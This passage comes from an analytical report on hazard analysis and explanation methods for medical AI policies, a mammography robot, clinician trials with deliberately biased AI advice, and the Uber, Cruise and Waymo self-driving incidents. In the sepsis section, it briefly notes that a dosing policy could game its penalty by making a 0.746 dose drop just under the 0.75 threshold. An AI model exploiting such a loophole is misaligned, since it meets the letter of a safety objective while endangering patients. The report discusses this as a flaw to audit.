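The engineers then looked for sudden changes in dose in the records of 2,160 test patients. They counted any change greater than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The policy chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 in the same units.

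| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one sudden change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% |

To modify the policy, the team gave it the change from the previous dose as an extra input and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Sudden changes fell by 77.5%. Jia and colleagues consider their requirement met, which was to come close to doctors' practice, but the modified policy still had almost three times as many affected patients as the doctors did. They also made both modifications at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

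The threshold also misses some large changes in dose. With these five levels, only a jump between zero and the highest dose exceeds 0.75. A fall from 0.786 to 0.04 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither counted nor penalized, even though it cuts the dose by 95%. A policy could score better by making this slightly smaller jump instead. The recorded doses would be enough to check how many of the improved cases did so.

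The team identified the hazard from the guidewords and the consultant's knowledge, and confirmed it by counting recommended doses. No explanation of the policy revealed it. The team trained random forests to imitate the doctors and the modified policy only afterwards, and used them to measure how much each input mattered. The modified policy relied on sensible inputs, such as a score for organ failure, and spread its reliance more evenly across inputs than the doctors did.

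This explanation could not have revealed the hazard even if it had come first. The random forests predicted only whether a patient would receive any vasopressor, so a first dose of 0.04 and a first dose of 0.786 counted as the same decision. The safety case still lists "interpretability" as a barrier that helps the doctor make the final decision. The ranking is the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to tell that today's recommendation is a jump from the previous dose. A screen that shows the two doses side by side would make the jump visible.

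### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, another policy for sepsis, learned from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, with a reward for 90-day survival. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* reports that Yan Jia, who led both studies described above, identified a hazard in the policy: it had no fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four such decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them across the 984,269 decision points in the records.

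| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

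Across all four, Festor and colleagues count 21,489 unsafe decisions by doctors and 20,079 by the AI Clinician. When they retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a value chosen by trial and error, its count fell to 18,929. That is 12% below the doctors' count but only about 6% below the original system's. Because a few readings define each unsafe decision, a simple program outside the model could flag every one for the doctor to confirm.

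Festor and colleagues used SHAP in an unusual way, to explain the doctors' decisions. They trained a model to predict when doctors would make each unsafe decision and applied SHAP to that model. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with little organ failure, perhaps because they judged that these patients could tolerate it. This helps hazard analysis because it suggests that the definition of "unsafe" includes some reasonable decisions. The team also suspects that some of the patients were near the end of life and that doctors had chosen not to treat them. An AI penalised for every such case might learn to overtreat.

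Another group rebuilt the AI Clinician's model and examined what it predicted would happen after each dose. In some cases it predicted that a patient would leave intensive care within four hours of a large dose of vasopressor, which is clinically implausible. The group also found that some recommendations of high doses might reflect very few similar patients in the data. A doctor can recognise such a prediction as wrong without understanding the mathematics, and engineers can trace it back to the data. Among the sepsis studies, this is the best evidence that explanations can help find hazards.

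Inspecting expectations one patient at a time is slow. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) presents a tool that automates part of the work. It maps only the patient states that a trained policy can lead to, a much smaller set than all possible states, and labels them in clinical terms. A verification program can then calculate, for example, how likely the policy is to lead to a given state. The result depends on a model of how patients respond to treatment. If that model wrongly predicts that patients will go home four hours after a large dose, the calculation will contain the same error.

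### MammoBot, a robot that holds patients

MammoBot is a research prototype with two robot arms that support patients during breast X-rays. It is meant for people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the required position. Staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. Thermal cameras track the patient's posture, and sensors in the robot's wrists measure force. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the system with help from radiographers, roboticists, lawyers and people with spinal injuries.

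The team drew the procedure as a chart, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and applied SHARD to each step. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient is still. A patient might misunderstand an instruction, or move away before the arms have returned to rest.

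Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. The method makes this result somewhat more likely, because two of SHARD's five guidewords are "early" and "late", and the team used STPA only for human errors. But these hazards could occur whatever their share of the total, and an FMEA of the motors and sensors would probably have missed most of them.

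The countermeasures are mainly interlocks. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. After any interruption, the system must recheck the posture, the planned movement and the patient's readiness. The analysis tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. No one has yet tested these measures with patients.

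Two of the requirements call for simple explanations. The screen must give the reason for any delay and show when an automatic decision, such as the detected posture, is still provisional. A message such as "waiting for the patient to be still" is more reliable than a reasoning trace because it comes directly from the interlock causing the delay.

The paper describes no learned movement policy and uses no explanation method for neural networks. If a learned model estimated the patient's posture, the interlocks would depend on that estimate. The lock could open at the wrong moment if the model counted a wheelchair's warm backrest as part of the patient's body and classified the posture as stable. A heatmap or a counterfactual might help engineers find that cause during testing, and they could confirm it by changing the backrest's temperature.

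In SRT-H, a learned surgical robot, one network chooses the next step of the operation and expresses it in words, and another turns the words and camera images into movement. A surgeon could read "clip the duct" and agree even though the instrument is about to close on the artery beside it, because the words describe the plan but not where the second network has located the duct. Timing would matter just as much for a learned exoskeleton, which could make its wearer fall by pushing a leg a fraction of a second late.

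### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, published in *JAMA*. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with breathing failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with AI predictions, and some of those predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-ray, which could show that a model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

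| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps restored about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when the AI's advice was biased, and even that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who relied on the explanation to protect them from biased advice would still have done much worse than with no AI at all.

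Drug doses are harder to study because the right dose is often unknown. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much advice influenced doctors' prescriptions, not whether the prescriptions were correct. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a ranking of the inputs behind it.

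The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, compared with prescriptions made without advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. These doctors may have been checking the advice carefully, or the inputs may have reflected an unusual but correct pattern. The experiment included no deliberately unsafe advice, so it can't show whether explanations help doctors reject it.

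Nagendran and colleagues also review earlier studies that did include bad advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, on psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) then tested unsafe advice in a more realistic setting. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. They chose doses, saw advice from a fictional AI, and could then change the doses. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar past cases, the estimated value of different doses, predicted mortality, and a ranking of inputs.

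Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The averages for each explanation were 94 and 75, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 and from the safe advice by 0.04, so they seem to have rejected most of the dangerous doses, apparently recognising them from the doses themselves.

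In an apparent preprint of this work, Nagendran and Festor wrote that the "lack of rescue" casts doubt on whether explanations protect against bad advice. The published version is more cautious, because 19 doctors were too few to detect a moderate effect. Every doctor also saw the explanations, so the study can't show how they would have done without them. How much doctors looked at an explanation also doesn't show how much they used it, since one glance might be enough to see that a reason is absurd.

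*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a similar simulation with 228 trials. Doctors committed to a dose before seeing the AI's advice, then changed it in 46% of trials. They rejected most of the unsafe recommendations. Doctors who accepted unsafe advice most often tended to have started with unusual doses, but the link was not statistically significant, so a hospital could not use it to identify doctors at risk.

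HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* describes a study in which 24 clinicians thought aloud while using the AI Clinician on four cases. The researchers observed four behaviours, which they called ignore, rely, consider and negotiate. An explanation can protect a patient only if the clinician examines it, and clinicians who ignore the AI or simply rely on it have little reason to do so.

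These experiments tested heatmaps, rankings and other fixed displays. A newer system that answers a doctor's questions might make its errors easier to notice, or it might make them more convincing. The experiments also used written cases and mannequins rather than real patients, whose condition can change over several hours and give the doctor another chance to notice a mistake.

### A clinician's check as a countermeasure

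A hazard log for advisory software might list "a clinician will check the explanation" as a countermeasure. To include this check in a risk calculation, engineers need to know how often it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 recommendations. If clinicians miss one in ten of these, the rate Chambers assumed for the remote operator of his factory vehicle, one recommendation in 1,000 leads to dangerous treatment. If they miss nine in ten, as the general practitioners did, nine in 1,000 do, and the check removes only a tenth of the risk.

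The intensive-care doctors did much better than the general practitioners, probably because the unsafe doses were extreme and the intensive-care doctors knew the drugs well. The check is therefore likely to be weakest when the advice is wrong but plausible. It is also less independent than it looks, because the explanation comes from the same model as the advice. If the record contains another patient's blood pressure, both the dose and its explanation will depend on the wrong reading.

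Several stronger countermeasures work without an explanation. In the York workflow, the doctor writes down a dose before seeing the AI's. The 2025 simulation shows that the AI can still influence the doctor. However, the software could compare the two doses and request a second doctor when they differ widely. A separate program could hold back any sudden change in dose until someone confirms it.

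Explanations are more likely to help before release, when a team has weeks to examine them and can test each suspicion on thousands of records. Such a team can find faults like the implausible discharges from intensive care, which a doctor with 80 seconds per patient would probably miss.

If engineers still want to rely on a clinician's check, they can measure how often clinicians miss errors by giving them deliberately wrong advice, some of it only slightly wrong, with and without the explanation. The hazard analysis can then use the measured miss rate instead of an assumed one. For a robot that moves the patient, the test would also have to run at the robot's normal speed, because a clinician who notices the error after the arm has moved is too late to prevent the injury.

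## What accident investigators and safety engineers use in practice

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends improvements, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Their public records on self-driving cars show what evidence the agencies and companies used to find the causes of accidents and choose fixes.

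### The Uber collision in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the investigators a summary of the car's data and, at their request, a playback of its sensor readings. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her |
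|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

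The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would follow its lane. Although the woman was walking across the road the whole time, the software predicted only 1.2 seconds before impact that she would enter the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

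A second set of rules then delayed braking for one second so that the software could recheck the danger or the operator could take over, because Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms. After that, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

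Uber changed all these rules. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, braked without the one-second delay, and braked even when it could not prevent a crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also let the braking force build up four times faster, at 20 metres per second cubed.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the braking changes alone would have achieved. The car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman, when the software recognised the emergency. At the new rate, it would have reached its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds, having covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18 metres per second. Over the remaining 15.5 metres, its speed would have fallen to

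√(18² − 2 × 7 × 15.5) ≈ 10.3 metres per second

or about 23 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. This assumes that the limit itself stayed the same and ignores any delay in the brakes.

Uber tested the changes by running the recorded sensor data through its new software. It reported that the software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes too, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

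The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't specify whether the classifier was a learned model or explain why the classification kept changing. An explanation method might have helped find the reason, but the fix did not depend on it, because the new software keeps track of an object's movement whatever label the classifier gives it.

In its final report, the NTSB put much of its emphasis on problems with how Uber ran its tests, which an explanation of the classifier would not have revealed. Uber had not adequately managed the risks from limitations it expected in its software, rarely checked what its operators were doing, and had removed the second operator from each car.

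### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and later released Exponent's analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent replayed the car's logs frame by frame, studied design documents and Cruise's own analysis, and interviewed Cruise's engineers. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car moved off again because its collision detector had classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The detector located the impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects, and just before the impact the laser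 scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg.

After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to reject the spot as a stopping place.

Exponent's study of the design also ruled out poor pedestrian recognition as a plausible cause of the dragging. The software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently before the impact. But after a collision, it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would not have changed its response. Better recognition might have helped before the impact, but it would not by itself have kept the car from moving off.

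Before Exponent reported, Cruise had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out whether and when the fault could recur. Its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), describes the condition as a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. An engineer could copy that description into a hazard log. Cruise updated the collision detector and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the new version.

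Cruise blacked out much of the technical detail before releasing Exponent's analysis, and the legible text doesn't specify whether the collision detector was learned. It does describe the model that predicted other road users' movements as deep learning. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises how the car used those predictions. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane. The predicted paths of the woman and the other car soon indicated that they would collide, but the software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path.

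Exponent and Koopman draw different conclusions from the same logs. To avoid the woman completely, the taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the taxi had been tracking a pedestrian stranded in traffic and should have treated that as a warning. He also notes that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". The logs record what the car did, but people still have to decide which situations it should have been ready for.

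Two weeks after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. It closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business. The recall covered only the collision detector, not the learned prediction that had allowed the taxi to speed up towards a woman in a crosswalk.

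### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into violations of this rule, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. No crash had occurred, and the agency learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta. Texas officials counted at least 19 more violations between the start of the school year and December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

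Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, 5 November. The definite start date suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse, but it doesn't show whether the update changed a learned model or ordinary code. Waymo appears to have left the form's field for the cause blank. Cruise had entered "not reported" in that field, as had Waymo in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about collisions with gates and chains.

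NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a single violation. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Investigators reconstructed the sequence partly from video.

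The car's question partly explains its behavior, because it shows that the car had not simply overlooked the bus. Retraining it to detect buses would therefore probably not have prevented this violation. The engineer has to consider why the assistant answered wrongly and why one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. Possible countermeasures include a clearer video feed, confirmation from a second assistant, or a rule that the car remains stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

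The violations continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports one on 25 March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

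The fix may have reduced violations even if most of the incidents happened after it. The recalled software was in use for about three months, and the school year then continued for about six. With invented rates of ten violations a month before the fix and six a month after, the totals would be 30 before and 36 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 40%. NHTSA has not made the total public, and to judge the fix engineers would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met. Even a 40% reduction would leave children at risk, so the query is justified whether or not the fix helped.

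NHTSA is also investigating a collision that injured a child. It opened the case in January, five days after Waymo reported the crash (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

### What public records leave out

The next table compares the three cases with the most detailed records.

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Austin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Data summary and sensor playback | Log replay, design documents and interviews | Video and the remote assistant's reply |
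| What failed | Rules for predicting paths and for braking | Collision detector, with a map error | Remote assistant's answer; investigation still open |
| Was that part learned? | Apparently not, though the classifier may have been | Not stated | The assistant was human; the car's part is not public |
| How the company tested the fix | Reran the recorded data with new software | Not stated | Not public |

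In these records, investigators relied mainly on replaying logs and on knowing how the designers meant the system to work. None of the records describes anyone finding the cause with a heatmap, a counterfactual explanation or any similar method, and none describes a full review of the code. Exponent worked from architecture diagrams and conversations with engineers, and it didn't have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

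Companies may still have used explanation methods internally, since they rarely publish their own analyses. Suppose that a company is as likely as not to have used one, and that a company which did so would mention it publicly one time in ten. If its public documents mention none, the probability that it used one falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Motional's phantom vehicle, found in track tests of a concept layer, became public because researchers wrote a paper about it. A similar discovery inside another company might never appear in a recall notice.

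The records are probably also biased toward causes that people can read. Investigators could identify Uber's rule about discarded positions because the software's designers could describe it. If the classifier was bad at recognising people pushing bicycles, the log would show only a series of changing labels. An end-to-end controller may produce no labels. Investigators would then see camera images and a planned path, and would need experiments or explanation methods to find out how the images led to the path.

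Public records on medical devices are usually less detailed. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and the agency publishes these reports. Many are short, and the FDA warns that a report alone does not establish that the device caused the harm. Without an investigation, a report is unlikely to show whether a surgical robot's learned controller failed, a mechanical part broke or the surgeon gave the wrong command.

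### Event recorders for other robots

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe and San Francisco collisions because both cars had recorded their sensor readings and many intermediate results. Other kinds of robot may record much less. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a proposal from an international group of researchers, developers, insurers and officials to put a recorder like an aircraft's black box in every autonomous system, including drones, robot lawnmowers and medical devices that use AI.

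The group also wants companies to assess risks before deployment and to publish the recordings and what they learn from interviews after an accident. It expects pressure from insurers, courts and customers to be enough without a legal requirement, because insurers want to know the risks before they offer cover and courts need evidence to assign liability.

The most useful recorder for a learned controller would probably store the sensor readings, the exact version of the network and any random numbers it used. Engineers could then reproduce the decision, rerun it with one element of the scene removed at a time, and apply explanation methods invented after the accident. They could do none of this if the recorder stored only the robot's actions and its reasoning trace. Recordings from some robots would be harder to publish than others, because a care robot's cameras, for example, may film people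 washing or dressing.

A recording also helps only once someone looks at it. At 2:14 a.m., Cruise had the full video of its collision, but staff did not post it to the response team's channel until 6:28 a.m. The lawyers who reviewed the response found no sign that Cruise questioned its remote assistants until weeks later, when two of the assistants described how the car had moved after the impact.

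### What engineers and certifiers want

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 interviews with experts in AI, explanation methods and certification. The experts considered explanations helpful during development because they can expose a model's biases and failures. They expected less benefit in certification, which depends on complete and correct information about a system. This distinction is reasonable, because a developer can test a suggestion and drop it if it fails, whereas an assessor who accepts a wrong explanation may approve an unsafe machine. The interviews recorded only the experts' expectations and did not measure whether explanations improved anyone's work.

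In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked specialists what they would want a robot to explain. A motion planner is a program that computes how a robot should move to reach a goal. The study concerned classical planners, not learned ones, but classical planners also return either a path or a failure message without giving a reason. Of the 29 participants, 26 were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or university faculty, and only one worked in industry.

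When the researchers asked why planners typically fail or move a robot unexpectedly, most answers were about the planning method, such as a poor starting guess or too little computing time. But many participants described the robot's surroundings, such as an object that was too close or a cluttered space, when asked which automatic explanations would be useful. They also wanted to know why a planner had taken so long, why it had not found a better path, and why two constraints conflicted. Participants gave some reasons only after seeing pictures of specific tasks, so a general list of questions may miss what engineers need for a particular robot.

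The preference for explanations about the surroundings suits hazard analysis, because a triggering condition is usually a fact about the surroundings. However, the participants were thinking about failed or odd movements, not injuries. To find a reason themselves, they often changed a setting and reran the planner. Uber similarly checked ideas about the cause by running its recorded data through new software, and Cruise did so with simulations.

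In *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025) asked five risk assessment practitioners from four companies to use a behaviour tree to analyse a robot arm that collects parts for an assembly line in an area it shares with people. The tree is a readable diagram of the robot's task, showing its actions, the order in which it tries them, and what it does if one fails. Each practitioner spent an hour using the tree to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how the robot puts a part down, then copied the results into the software that displays the tree.

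The participants found the tree more useful for displaying risks and explaining them to programmers than for identifying them. Two of the three who had worked with the robot before relied on the tree less and found it somewhat simplistic. The other three used it to work out what could go wrong at each step, but it may have narrowed the search for two of them, and the researchers had to remind them that they could add to it. Three participants left out some information when they copied their results into the software.

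The worked example given to participants shows another limitation. For the step of picking up a part, it lists "item dropped" as a possible failure, but the only effect it gives is a production delay. A falling part could also injure someone's hand or foot. The tree shows that the robot might drop something, but the analyst still has to work out who could be hit.

This small trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tree helped people find more risks. Ghzouli and colleagues plan to measure this in later work. Four of the five participants wanted a more detailed tree so they could make fewer assumptions. The designers of a programmed robot can supply that detail, just as Cruise's engineers could tell Exponent how the car would respond to each type of impact. For an end-to-end controller, someone would have to derive the tree from the robot's behaviour, so the tree would have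 the weaknesses of a surrogate.
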